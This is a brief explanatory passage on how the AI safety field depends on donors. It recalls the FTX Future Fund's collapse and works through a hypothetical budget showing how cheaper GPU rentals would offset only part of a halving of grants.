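The AI safety field has lost a major funder once before. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed more than $160 million in 2022 to work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned within days. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors.

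Cheap chips would make up for only part of a loss like that. Suppose donors halve their grants to a research group that spends $7 million a year on staff and $3 million on computing. If rents fell from $2.74 to $0.88 a GPU-hour, the group could keep all its computing for just under $1 million, but it could afford only about 58 per cent of its staff. In a credit bust, with rents unchanged, it would have to halve both. Donors could reduce the damage by moving money out of AI shares before a crash and into funds that hold cash or government bonds, though those who expect AI shares to keep rising would expect to give up gains by doing so.
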